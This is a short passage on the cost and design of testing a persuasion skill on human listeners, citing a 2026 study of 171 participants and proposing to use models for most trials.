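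Testing with human listeners would show whether the skill works on people, but it is expensive and needs its own controls, because people's opinions can shift in any conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared persuasive conversations with control conversations and had 171 participants in total. The invented experiment would need 233 people in each group even if every trial were independent. It would be cheaper to use models for most trials and recruit people only to compare solitary practice with interaction.
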